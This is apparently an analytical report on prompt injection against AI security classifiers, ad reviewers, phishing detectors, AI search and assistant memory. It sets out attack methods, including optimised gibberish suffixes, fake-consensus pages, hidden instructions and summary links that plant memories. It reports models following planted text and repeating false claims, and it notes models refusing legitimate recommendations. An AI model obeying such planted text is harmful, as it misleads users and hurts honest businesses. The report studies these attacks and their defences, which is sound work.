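The test contained no harmless scripts, so it can't show how often these models would block honest customers. A model that called everything malicious would have scored 100%.

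Cloudflare recommends deleting comments before a model reads the code. This would remove the messages in FRUITSHELL and in the script from Ukraine, but not the one in Skynet, which was part of the program's data.

### One advertisement with 24 hidden attempts

Advertising platforms use AI to check advertisements for scams. In March 2026, Unit 42, the research group of security company Palo Alto Networks, described a web page that sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page also contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. The scammers made some of the text invisible and repeated the instruction to approve in several languages. They encoded other parts so that the browser would decode them only after a delay, when an initial scan might already be over. One version imitated the structured result that review software might expect, with the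 approval already filled in. A scammer can add more versions with almost no effort and needs only one to work.

Unit 42 describes this in a heading as the first real-world bypass of AI advertisement review, but says in the text below that it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against an advertisement checker in use. It therefore found an attempted bypass. Nobody has shown that an AI reviewer ever read the page or approved it.

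The same distinction applies to Unit 42's wider survey of instructions planted in web pages. Attempts to get past content moderation made up 9.5%, 14.2% were meant to destroy data, and 28.6% were only meant to produce irrelevant output, such as a recipe. Unit 42 ranks the attempts by the harm the writer intended, because it has little information about which ones succeed. An instruction to delete a database is therefore rated critical even if no AI has ever followed it.

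*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) measured how often models followed instructions planted in pages. The rate reached 8% for smaller models that received the pages as plain text, and it was lower when the input preserved the page's structure. An advertisement checker might do better or worse, depending on its model and instructions.

### Fake login pages that claim to be training exercises

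The most detailed experiment on safety labels concerns phishing sites, which imitate a company's login page to steal passwords. In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) built fake login pages for ten well-known brands, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. They wrote 25 messages addressed to an AI model and put each in eight places on each brand's page, which made 2,000 pages. Four models from 2025 received each page's code, screenshot and web address, and had to judge whether it was phishing. Without the added messages, every model identified every page correctly in five trials.

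The researchers tried a short request, a detailed one with instructions on how to inspect a page, and a set of defences. The defences marked the page's content as untrusted, told the model to ignore any instructions in it, supplied brands' genuine web addresses and checked the format of the answer. For each, the table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded and the percentage of 250 ordinary, little-known websites that the models wrongly flagged.

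| Model | Attack success, short request | Attack success, detailed request | Attack success, defences | False alarms, short request | False alarms, defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9 | 10.1 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1 | 76.2 | 26.1 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 75.6 | 61.7 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7 | 55.4 | 36.7 | 6.5 | 25.2 |

An attack counted as successful if the model gave any answer other than "phishing", including a refusal or an answer that software couldn't read. GPT-5's 39.9% is therefore not the share of pages it called safe. The success rates overstate the danger for a system that sends unclear cases to a person.

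False claims that the page belonged to a training or research exercise worked best. With the short request, they succeeded in 58.3% of cases on GPT-5 and 97.3% on Grok 4 Fast. The pages' addresses were random letters, which should have made the claims hard to believe. These labels were more vulnerable to a plain statement than to a command, as were the business recommendations that Caville and colleagues manipulated.

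The defences were less effective on real phishing sites. Koide and colleagues added messages to 25 sites that all the models had recognised as phishing, producing 225 altered pages. With the defences, 20 of these got past GPT-5, compared with 5 of the 2,000 artificial pages. The rate of false alarms with the defences also varied. Gemma 3 wrongly flagged a quarter of the ordinary websites, which would be unacceptable for a service that blocks pages automatically.

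Error rates for email are harder to interpret. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports accuracy of up to 95% and attack success rates of 10–40% for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3. In one of its English tests, GPT-4o labelled 89.9% of the emails correctly, but only 32% of those it flagged were phishing. The published rates are consistent with a set of 9 phishing emails and 170 legitimate ones, with GPT-4o catching 8 of the phishing emails and wrongly flagging 17 of the legitimate ones. If the test had only 9 phishing emails, missing one more would have lowered the detection rate by 11 percentage points. False alarms also depended heavily on language, with Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagging 2.4% of the legitimate emails in English and 30.6% in Bangla.

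### When a label closes the case

High accuracy can hide a serious increase in missed threats, because most files and emails are harmless. Suppose a company checks 100,000 files a month, of which 1,000 are malicious. An LLM labels each file, and software closes the case on any file labeled "safe". The model normally misses 2% of the malicious files, or 20, and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, or 990.

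Suppose attackers now add text to 100 malicious files that the model would otherwise have caught, and the text works 35% of the time, the rate Fetterman gives for the best techniques. The model misses 35 more files, or 55 in total. Its accuracy falls only from 98.990% to 98.955%, which a manager would hardly notice, but almost three times as many malicious files get through.

An attacker who needs only one success can also try again. If each attempt has a 35% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.65³, or about 73%.

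Suppose the company also runs every file labelled safe in a sandbox, an isolated computer where software monitors what the file does, and that this check misses 20% of malicious files. If its errors are independent of the model's, it misses 4 of the original 20 files, or 11 of the 55.

| What happens to a file labelled "safe" | Threats missed without planted text | Threats missed with planted text |
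|---|---|---|
| The case closes automatically | 20 | 55 |
| An independent second check follows | 4 | 11 |
| A second check follows, but the same text always fools it | 4 | 39 |

With the independent check, the planted text lets 7 more threats through, rather than 35 more. The last row shows what could happen if the second check were another LLM reading the same file. It would still catch most of the first model's ordinary mistakes, but none of the 35 that the attackers caused.

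A sandbox doesn't read comments, so planted text alone shouldn't affect its verdict. But malware authors were evading sandboxes long before they started planting text for AI models. Skynet, for example, checked for signs that it was running on a simulated computer. If the files with planted text are also good at evading sandboxes, both checks will fail on some of the same files, and the company will miss more than 11.

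The second check has to process about 98,000 files to catch 44 of the 55 threats. If it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless files, it also adds about 980 false alarms a month. Juraj Janosik, ESET's vice-president for artificial intelligence, told Help Net Security that some non-AI checks may be cheaper and more reliable than trying to solve every problem with complex AI models. A company could therefore run such checks on every file first and use a model only on those that remain unclear.

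## Product recommendations in AI search

Sellers want AI search services to find their products, prefer them and name them. When a shopper asks such a service which coffee machine to buy, the software retrieves pages that match the question, often re-ranks them, and passes the best few to a model that writes the answer. A seller can edit its own page and publish or pay for others, so it can try to influence all three steps. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation (GEO), after search engine optimisation (SEO), the older practice of getting pages to rank high in ordinary search results. GEO ranges from writing clear product descriptions to planting commands for the model.

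The commercial stakes may be large. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin et al.) cites Amazon's report that shoppers who used its assistant Rufus were over 60% more likely to complete a purchase. But people who ask an assistant about a product may already be closer to buying, so the figure doesn't show that the answers caused the purchases.

### Three experiments from 2024

The first systematic experiments date from 2024. Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, invented ten coffee machines and gave their details to Llama 2, an open model, with a request for an affordable one. The model almost never recommended the ColdBrew Master, which cost $199. The researchers then had a computer search for a string of text that would make the model list this machine first. The search tries to minimise a quantity called the loss:

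loss = −log P("1. ColdBrew Master" | instructions, product list, request)

P is the probability that the model's answer begins with those words, so the loss approaches zero as P approaches 1. The search has four steps:

1. Put a row of asterisks in the machine's product entry.
2. Use the model's internal values to estimate which replacement tokens would reduce the loss most.
3. Pick one position at random and put one of the most promising tokens there.
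4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, in this case 2,000 times.

The resulting text looks like gibberish to a person, but after about 100 rounds the ColdBrew Master went from unranked to first. The model described it as "relatively inexpensive", although the same list included machines for $29 and $59.

The added text was unreliable at first, improving the ColdBrew Master's rank in only about 40% of trials when the researchers shuffled the product list. For a cheaper machine that usually came second, similar text lowered its rank about as often as it raised it. The text became much more reliable when the researchers also shuffled the list while tuning the text. However, the method requires access to the model's internal values, which companies like OpenAI don't publish. A seller would have to tune the text on an open model and hope that it also worked on a closed one.

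Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, used a method that needs only the model's answers. They took pages from real manufacturers' websites, covering eight brands in each of 50 product categories. One LLM proposed text to add to a page, and a second read all eight pages in the category and recommended products. The first LLM then tried to improve the most successful additions. In each category, the researchers promoted the product that the second LLM normally ranked lowest. It rose by an average of 3.4 places with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 5.0 with GPT-4 Turbo and 6.0 with Llama 3 70B, out of a possible seven.

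The researchers had also swapped descriptions between products to see what the models based their rankings on. GPT-4 Turbo relied heavily on the product's name and very little on its page content. An honest seller with an unknown brand might therefore have gained little from a better description, while planted text moved the product five places.

To test a commercial service, the researchers put altered pages on their own server and asked an online model from Perplexity, an AI search company, to read them. Text developed against GPT-4 Turbo raised the products by almost three places in the model's ranking on average. Because the researchers supplied the links, the test shows that a page could influence the ranking once the model read it, but not that Perplexity would have found the page by itself.

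*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2025) describes a test closer to a real search. The researchers published pages for fictitious cameras and asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot to choose between these cameras and real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Adding a hidden instruction to a fictitious camera's page raised its recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for the real cameras. The pages would not have ranked high in an ordinary search, so the researchers had to name their website in the request, which few shoppers would do.

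They avoided this problem in another test by using two existing pages about their research group, both of which ranked in the top five search results. They added a footnote to one page claiming that page was the only reliable source about the group's work. GPT-4o and Perplexity repeated the claim, and Bing Copilot and Perplexity often failed to cite the group's main website. After the researchers reported their results in March 2024, Microsoft added protections to Bing.

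### Pushing a rival out of the answer

Traditional SEO mostly raises the ranking of a seller's own page. Text planted for an AI search engine can also tell the model that a competitor is unsafe or unreliable, or tell it not to mention the competitor. Nestaas and colleagues had Bing Copilot compare only their fictitious cameras. Without planted instructions, it recommended both of two similar cameras every time. Planting an instruction on one camera's page made Bing 2.5 times as likely to recommend that camera as the other. Bing had already been recommending that camera every time, so its advantage came entirely from Bing recommending the other one less often.

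The instruction doesn't have to be on the page of the product it promotes. In a test with invented news sites, Nestaas and colleagues used a separate page to promote one site and suppress all the others. This worked on Bing at most 25% of the time, compared with at least 95% for direct attacks. But in 80% of the successful cases, the answer never mentioned the page that contained the instruction. A seller who benefited could plausibly deny involvement, and a victim would have trouble finding out what had happened.

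### Why every seller might do it

If one seller gains by planting text, its rivals have a reason to do the same. Nestaas and colleagues describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each seller does better by planting text whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if none of them did it.

Suppose 100 buyers ask an assistant about two equally good packaging suppliers, A and D. The invented figures below show how many orders each receives.

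| | D plants no text | D plants text |
|---|---|---|
| A plants no text | A 50, D 50 | A 20, D 80 |
| A plants text | A 80, D 20 | A 35, D 35 |

If A stays honest, D gets 80 orders by planting text and 50 by staying honest. If A plants text, D gets 35 orders by planting text too and 20 by staying honest. D therefore does better by planting text whatever A does, and the same is true for A. If both plant text, each gets 35 orders instead of the 50 they would get if both stayed honest.

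Job applicants who hide text in their résumés face a similar incentive, but a ranking of applicants always puts someone first, so one applicant's loss is another's gain. A shopping assistant, however, can recommend nothing, and in the bottom right cell of the table, 30 buyers get no useful recommendation and order elsewhere or not at all.

The experiments only partly match the table. Nestaas and colleagues had four products compete and increased the number with planted text from zero to four. The numbers on their graphs appear to be the change in a seller's own recommendation rate when it adds planted text. On Bing, the first seller to do so gained nothing, the second and third gained about 30 percentage points each, and the fourth lost 16. On Perplexity running Claude 3 Opus, the fourth seller lost 99 points because the model often refused to recommend anything after encountering several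 attacks.

On that reading, the last honest seller would have done best to stay honest. Changing the bottom-right cell of the table to zero for both sellers gives the same result. If A plants text, D now gets 20 orders by staying honest and none by planting text too. A model that starts discounting pages when both sellers plant text can therefore remove the incentive to copy a cheating rival, but the first seller to cheat still gains. It would be better for the model to discount only the pages with planted text.

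A content provider's gains from milder forms of GEO may also erode when several providers optimise at once, according to *C-SEO Bench*, a 2025 study cited by Caville and colleagues.

### Most commands fail before the model writes its answer

All three 2024 experiments gave the model the altered page or ensured that the model would find it. Yin and colleagues tested what happens without that guarantee. They built a product search with real Amazon listings, in which a retriever picked ten listings, a re-ranker ordered them, and a generator read the top five and recommended three. They added text to the tenth-ranked listing, which would otherwise not have reached the generator. They then reran the whole search, so the added text could also affect whether the retriever picked the listing.

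The table shows results for five kinds of added text, averaged over two retrievers. The third column shows how often the product was among the final three recommendations when the researchers kept its listing among the ten, and the last column shows how often it was among the final three in the full search.

| Added text | Listing still among the ten retrieved (%) | Recommended, retrieval guaranteed (%) | Recommended, full search (%) |
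|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that concludes in the product's favour | 95 | 50 | 54 |
| Customer testimonials with comparisons | 92 | 55 | 47 |
| Text improved by an LLM, as in Pfrommer and colleagues | 88 | 57 | 40 |
| Fixed instruction that redefines the task | 59 | 44 | 15 |
| Computer-optimised gibberish, as in Kumar and Lakkaraju | 71 | 1 | 1 |

The fixed instruction lost most of its effect in the full search because it contained nothing about the product, so the retriever often ranked other listings higher. The reasoning text did slightly better in the full search than with guaranteed retrieval. It tended to repeat the shopper's question several times, which made the listing look more relevant to the retriever.

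Yin and colleagues correctly conclude that attacks like the gibberish mostly fail before they reach the generator, but the re-ranker was a bigger obstacle than retrieval. Even with guaranteed retrieval, the re-ranker put these listings in its top five only about 5% of the time. Kumar and Lakkaraju's method tunes text for the model that writes the answer, and the re-ranker has a different task. The two results are compatible because the coffee machine experiment leaves out re-ranking, which many real systems use.

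The rates could be too high or too low for a real shop. The researchers used one small model, Qwen3-8B, for both re-ranking and writing, partly because earlier work had found it easy to manipulate. They also gave it only titles and descriptions, whereas a shop can use sales figures and verified ratings that a seller can't easily fake. But they promoted a listing from last place, and a seller who starts in sixth place has less far to go. The order of the rows is probably more reliable than the numbers, because it has a simple explanation: text that a shopper might find relevant also helps the page get through the search.

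### Twenty attempts at the top spot

SIREN, which Caville and colleagues published in July 2026, shows what a seller could achieve by repeatedly editing a page that AI search has already found. It works much like the method of Pfrommer and colleagues, but it uses real web pages and changes only one of them. One model edits the page to promote a chosen business, a second recommends businesses based on all the pages, and a third reports the business's new rank. The first model then tries again, up to 20 times.

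The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 to recommend restaurants, hotels and wildlife tours. In seven of the eight combinations of question and model, the target business was missing from the original recommendations. SIREN's edits moved the business to first place in 62 of 124 trials. Without them, it never came first in 160 repetitions, so the edits caused the change.

Most successes took repeated attempts. In the trials that covered all 23 editing techniques, the first attempt succeeded 13% of the time with Haiku and never with Sonnet. Within 20 attempts, the success rates rose to 61% and 26%. When the researchers reused the successful edits in new sessions, the business still came first 94% of the time with Haiku and 58% with Sonnet. A seller could therefore test edits privately and publish only the version that worked.

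Plain claims outperformed instructions most in visible text, where claims and ready-made lists reached first place in 10 of 12 trials and instructions in 2 of 12. Sonnet sometimes called an instruction an instruction and identified the page it came from.

In one case, SIREN moved a wildlife tour operator from outside Sonnet's top three to first place by editing link titles and image descriptions on the operator's own website, leaving the visible text unchanged. General praise had little effect. Sonnet had justified its other choices with review scores, so the attacking model invented some for the operator, including first place among 123 activities. Sonnet then ranked the operator second but wrote that it was "claiming to be" top-rated. The next attempt repeated the claim on many links, and the operator dropped out of the top three again. On the ninth attempt, which used fewer repetitions,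 Sonnet put the operator first and stated the invented ranking as fact.

These results probably overstate what one seller can usually do. In six of the eight combinations, the edited page was an independent blog or guide, which most businesses can't rewrite. The edits could also include any false claim that helped, and Caville and colleagues did not test whether true claims would work as well. They also did not run a live search, so an edit that reached first place might have kept the page from being found. The tour operator case is more worrying because the operator only had to edit its own website.

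### False pages that contain no instruction

A seller can publish false evidence elsewhere without changing its own page. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced one or three of the ten search results with false pages that promoted a particular brand. An attack succeeded if the model recommended that brand in its final answer.

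| False material | Average success (%) | Success on the most affected model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in one page | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Hidden false facts in one page | 2.4 | 18.2 |
| A claim in the search summary that the page doesn't support | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| One page that imitates an authority | 14.2 | 27.3 |
| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8 | 72.7 |
| A false authority, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 37.2 | 75.0 |

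Hidden instructions hardly ever worked, although they had been the most effective method in the Bing tests of 2024. Faking agreement among sources often worked, and it succeeded more often as the number of different sources supporting the brand grew. Repeating the same source didn't help. The models seem to have treated different-looking sources as independent, even when the pages openly cited each other.

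The choice of model mattered more than any other factor. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the promoted brand, while GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in 0.8% of cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 12.5%, and Gemini 3 Flash in 31.4%. SIREN, which also tested Haiku 4.5, found a rate of 13% on the first attempt. The match is partly luck, since the two tests differ in many ways, but it suggests that one-shot tests understate what a seller can achieve by trying repeatedly.

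High resistance to manipulation can also hurt honest sellers. In a smaller test, Chen and colleagues asked models about add-ons for AI agents, where a recommendation is a command to install something. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw, a real agent framework, in eight of ten cases even when there were no false pages. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 accepted invented add-ons in 17 of 18 cases when several false sources agreed. A new company with a good product could lose sales because of either error.

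All these figures depend on the false pages ranking among the top search results. Getting three new pages there would be hard for a question about retirement accounts, for example, because many established companies compete for those places, but for some questions there is no competition.

### The best hot-dog-eating journalist

In February 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website about which technology journalists were best at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first, citing an invented championship in South Dakota. The others were a mix of made-up people and real reporters who had agreed to take part. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), the article took 20 minutes to write. Within a day, Google's Gemini, the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results, and ChatGPT were repeating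 the claim, though Anthropic's Claude reportedly was not.

The article contained no commands or hidden text. Unlike a recommendation planted in one assistant's memory, it could affect anyone who asked a relevant question. Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, an interview with Germain, describes a second test with invented traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. During the interview, the interviewer searched for them and got an AI Overview that described them as real.

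Germain chose a question that practically nobody asks. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data shows practically no search interest in the subject. Germain's page was therefore the obvious result to retrieve, and the model had no other page to compare it with. A careful person with only that page might also have struggled to disprove it, but most would have noticed that Germain had written it and named himself the winner.

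The test doesn't show that one blog post can determine the answer to a search for the best accounting software. That search returns many pages, rival companies have optimised theirs for years, and independent reviews contradict false claims. The test also doesn't show that Claude is generally safer, since Claude may have searched differently or not found the page. Chen and colleagues give better evidence on that point.

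Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to copy the trick with a competing article that put herself first in a later contest, but the AI still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks his claim had more support by then because his BBC article and several blogs had repeated it. The BBC article had explained that the claim was false. If he is right, reporting on a false claim can help it survive, at least with a model that counts mentions regardless of whether they support the claim.

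Germain argues that companies already do the same thing with serious subjects. In the interview, he mentions a study in which ChatGPT cited a list where a company ranked itself first in about 44% of searches for the best product of some kind. He also found AI answers about a medical product that drew on a company's fake study, and financial advice taken from sponsored articles. The 44% figure counts citations, so it doesn't measure how often the lists changed the recommendation. Some of those companies may also have deserved first place. Germain advises relying on AI for common knowledge, such as Plato's main ideas, and checking the original source for products, health or money.

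### What Google can do to offenders

On 15 May 2026, Google changed the definition of spam that opens its spam policy for web search. The old definition covered techniques to deceive users or to manipulate Google's systems into ranking content highly. The new one adds "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search", as shown in Schwartz's comparison of the two versions in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. Google's *Latest documentation updates* calls the change a clarification, and PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) likewise reports that it applies existing rules to AI answers without adding new ones.

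Google looks for violations with automated systems and, where needed, human reviewers. A site that breaks the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. If its owner keeps trying to evade the policy, for example by moving the content to a new site, Google may remove more of the owner's pages or exclude them from features such as Top Stories. Once a site complies, the automated systems may take months to recognise the change.

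Such penalties can change the sellers' dilemma. In the table above, when its rival is honest, D gets 80 orders by planting text and 50 by staying honest. Suppose Google removes D from the results if it detects the text, leaving D with no orders. If the chance of detection is p, D can expect 80 × (1 − p) orders, which is less than 50 when p exceeds 37.5%. The policy could therefore deter D without catching every case, if D has a valuable website to lose. A seller who promotes a product through disposable sites risks much less.

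Pages like Germain's are the hardest to detect. His article seems to fit the new definition, because he wrote it to make AI systems repeat a falsehood. But it was short, visible and on a real journalist's website, and it didn't use the hidden text, mass production or bought links that the policy describes in detail. Google can act against types of spam that it hasn't listed, but it has to notice them first. The policy also covers only Google Search, so a page that Google removes may still reach other companies' assistants.

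Some companies place sponsored articles on well-known websites to benefit from those sites' ranking. Google can penalise these pages in the results it shows to searchers outside the European Economic Area. It stopped doing so for searchers inside the area in August 2026, but may instead rank the pages separately from the rest of the site.

### Where ordinary optimisation ends

On the day it changed the policy, Google also published a guide to getting content into its AI answers. The guide recommends useful, original material and gives tips on images, video and local information (Google, 2026). In it, Google describes GEO as "still SEO" (quoted in Search Engine Journal) and lists popular tactics that website owners can ignore. So Google accepts that sellers will try to appear in AI answers, and objects only to some of their methods.

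| What a seller does | Google's position |
|---|---|
| Publishes original, useful product information | Encouraged |
| Adds an llms.txt file, a summary of the site meant for AI systems | Unnecessary for Google Search, but harmless |
| Puts white text on a white background for search systems | Spam |
| Adds text that only screen readers for blind visitors pick up | Allowed |
| Generates many pages that add little for readers | Spam |
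| Gives away products in return for articles that link to its site | Spam, unless the links are marked as sponsored |
| Publishes a "best of" list with its own product first | No rule of its own, but Google has warned against it |

The last row is the hardest to judge. Search Engine Roundtable's *April May 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (2026) notes Google's warning about self-serving lists, but a company may honestly believe its product is the best and give good reasons. Nestaas and colleagues saw the same difficulty in 2024. They found that a model tends to favour text that closely matches the shopper's request, so a page offering "the best and cheapest smartphones" does well when someone asks for exactly that. Matching search terms has long been normal SEO, so a search company would often have to check whether the claim is true before treating it as manipulation.

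Marketers can make a reasonable case that GEO is legitimate competition. Assistants need product information from somewhere, and the seller usually knows the product best. If sellers left their pages vague, answers would depend more on brand names, which already favor large companies. In the experiment by Pfrommer and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo ranked products largely by name. Bing recommended established cameras far more often than unknown ones before anyone planted text. For a small company with a good product, a page that is easy for a model to process may be the only affordable way to compete.

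That argument supports clear, true and visible information, but not invented reviews or false authority, which would help a bad newcomer as much as a good one and take sales from honest small companies too. Many marketers draw a similar line, though not always for the same reason. *Google's AI search optimization guide is right about the basics*, from the marketing firm CXL, includes "inauthentic" brand mentions among the tricks that mostly aren't worth the time. That objection is about effectiveness, and the results of Chen and colleagues suggest that it is wrong for some models. Schwartz, whose site belongs to the marketing software company Semrush, warns that some of the advice in circulation may break Google's rules.

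Kumar and Lakkaraju describe their technique as fairly benign, since a shop that wants more visibility isn't trying to steal data or hurt anyone. But the text they added gave the model no information about the coffee machine, and it steered a shopper who wanted an inexpensive machine to one of the pricier ones. A rival with a $29 machine would have lost the sale, and neither the seller nor the shopper could have explained why.

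Software that tries to separate persuasion from manipulation will also flag honest sellers. Yin and colleagues trained a small detector on examples of the attacks they had tested. When one listing in ten contained an attack, about 29% of the listings the detector flagged were ordinary. *SCI-Defense* (2026), which proposes a filter for persuasive attacks on product rankings, therefore aims to link every intervention to a particular listing and a reason, so the seller can be notified and appeal.

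## Companies that plant recommendations in an assistant's memory

A planted web page affects an answer only if the search finds it when a shopper asks. A seller can avoid relying on the search by getting a recommendation into the notes an AI assistant keeps about its user. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that 31 companies had tried this with "Summarize with AI" buttons and similar links. Its researchers call the practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning", a kind of memory poisoning, in which someone plants a false fact or an instruction in an assistant's notes about its user.

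### From a click to a later answer

Suppose supplier D publishes an article on how much weight cardboard boxes can hold and puts such a button above it.

1. D writes a request and builds it into a link to an AI assistant. Most major assistants accept a request as part of the web address.
2. The buyer clicks the button. The assistant opens in the buyer's own account with D's request already filled in. Depending on the assistant, the software sends the request immediately or waits for the buyer to press Enter.
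3. The request asks for a summary of the article. It also asks the assistant to remember D as a trusted source on packaging.
4. The assistant writes the summary and, if it follows the second part, saves a note.
5. Weeks later, the buyer asks which suppliers to consider. The software gives the model the saved notes along with the question, and the note about D may influence the answer.

The requests Microsoft found follow this pattern. One was for a summary of a financial blog post, with an added instruction to remember the blog "as the go-to source for Crypto and Finance related topics". The most aggressive ones contained a whole advertisement, with the product's features and selling points.

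Once the assistant has saved the note, D's website no longer has to rank well in a search. But the note affects only people who visited D's site and clicked. This group is small, though people who read about load limits for boxes may well be about to buy some.

### Why the note looks like the buyer's own preference

ChatGPT gained a memory feature in February 2024, and Willison (2024) found out how it worked by getting the model to print its hidden instructions. The model wrote notes using a tool called "bio", and the software added them to its input in future conversations, without changing the model itself. Users can view and delete these notes. Willison later reported, citing research by Johann Rehberger, that by May 2025 ChatGPT was also using a detailed summary of the user's earlier chats.

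The assistant stores a note from D's link in the same place as a note that the buyer likes short answers. Microsoft demonstrated this with an invented website. After a user clicked the site's summary button, the assistant's stored memories listed the site as a trusted source for future recommendations, though the user had expressed no such preference. Unless the software also records where a note came from, the model cannot later identify it as written by a seller.

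The assistant's own software puts the text from D's link where the user's words belong, so the link doesn't depend on the model confusing a web page with the user, as models did in the experiments by Ye and colleagues. This also defeats some defences. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) includes instructions that let a model save a memory only if the user typed a request for it. This rule should block an order hidden in an uploaded document, but a request from a link looks exactly like one the user typed.

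Users who check their notes may not notice the planted one, because they asked for few of the others either. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) analysed 7,051 updates to ChatGPT users' memories and found that only 4.64% came from a direct command. The system saved the rest automatically. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that developers often give such systems only vague rules, such as to save "relevant or important information". For someone who buys packaging, a claim about a trusted packaging supplier could easily qualify.

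### What Microsoft counted

Microsoft researchers reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 distinct requests meant to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes. The requests came from 31 companies, all legitimate businesses, in fields such as finance, health, law, software and recipes. One was a security company, and another promoted a web address that people could easily confuse with a well-known site's.

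The figure of 50 counts different wordings. It doesn't measure how many emails contained them or how many people clicked. The number of companies is probably too low, because a button on a website doesn't have to appear in an email. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) misreported the 50 requests as "over 50 companies".

*AI Recommendation Poisoning*, a later audit by Reflectiz, a company that sells website monitoring, found such buttons still in use. One was on the blog of a company that sells software for managing users' consent. The button offered a summary, but the request also included an instruction for the assistant to tag the page as a source of expertise "for future reference".

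Microsoft did not report how many memories the assistants saved, how long these lasted, or whether they changed what anyone bought. It said that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported earlier in Copilot, its own assistant. Reflectiz says the effect lasts indefinitely, but it gives no success rate either.

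These missing numbers could make a large difference. Suppose 10,000 people read D's article and 1% click the button. Half of those send the request, and the assistant saves a note for 40% of them, or 20 people. If one in ten later asks about packaging suppliers, and the note changes one answer in five, D has changed 0.4 answers on average. All these rates are invented, and a real one could be far higher or zero, but they show why the number of attempts is a poor measure of harm. A company might still try, because a button costs almost nothing and a single contract can be worth a great deal.

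Microsoft illustrates the danger with a hypothetical chief financial officer who clicks a summary button that plants a recommendation in an assistant's memory. Weeks later, the officer asks the assistant to compare cloud computing suppliers. It strongly recommends one called Relecloud, a fictitious name, and the officer's company signs a contract worth millions. Microsoft adds that this "isn't a thought experiment", referring to the attempts to plant recommendations, not to the contract. Search Engine Journal's *The Grounding Wars Are Coming* later opened with the same story but presented it as something that had happened to a real woman six weeks after her click.

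### Do planted memories last, and do they change advice?

Researchers have since tested parts of this chain, mostly in settings unlike a shopper's assistant. *MemoryDojo* (2026) traced planted text through agent frameworks, the software that developers use to build assistants. In one case, using a framework called Letta, an instruction from an email entered memory in the first session, and Letta was still supplying it to the model before the twentieth session. Letta always shows the model that part of its memory, so the planted text didn't need to be relevant to the task.

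Other frameworks first search the memory for relevant facts, but this doesn't reliably keep planted text out. In a second case, the search returned 12 facts, none of which contained the planted text. The software then added seven past episodes linked to those facts, and one of the episodes contained the planted text.

A planted memory matters only if it changes the advice. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested models on 100 scenarios, including some where the choice depends on the user's own values. When the memory contained only neutral notes, two of the models never picked an option without explaining the trade-off. With a planted preference in memory, the same two models picked one without explaining the trade-off in 80–95% of their answers. This shows that one stored line can strongly change advice, but none of the planted preferences promoted a brand, and a note calling D a trusted source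 might do much less.

Even when the advice changes, the buyer may not follow it. In an experiment on paid promotion reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose from lists in which one product in five was sponsored. The table shows how many chose a sponsored product.

| How people encountered the sponsored products | Chose one (%) |
|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 20 |
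| Search results that favoured them | 22.4 |
| A chatbot that favoured them in its list | 26.8 |
| A chatbot that actively argued for them | 61.2 |

The chatbots in this experiment had no planted memories. A note that D is a trusted source would probably have an effect closer to the third row's than the fourth's, because it doesn't include an instruction to argue for anything. The third row was not significantly higher than the second. A note containing a full advertisement might come closer to the last row, because it supplies the arguments.

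None of these studies followed a real company's button to a saved memory and then to a purchase. The evidence so far shows that companies try this and that each later step can happen in some system, but not how often all the steps happen together.

### Links that no longer send themselves

OpenAI had changed how these links work before Microsoft published its report. In April 2025, the security company Tenable told OpenAI that a link could make ChatGPT send a pre-filled request as soon as the page opened. Tenable's example was a request to answer only "yes" from then on and to save that instruction in memory. According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), a first fix didn't work, and in July OpenAI reported that it had added protections against automatic sending.

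Users later noticed the difference. *ChatGPT Auto Submit Query* (eeriemyxi, January 2026) explains that ChatGPT fills in the request but, by design, doesn't send it. In *It's Dead Jim?*, a user in OpenAI's forum who had set up ChatGPT as a browser's search engine with such links complained that each search now took extra steps. These sources are informal, but they agree with each other and with OpenAI's reply to Tenable.

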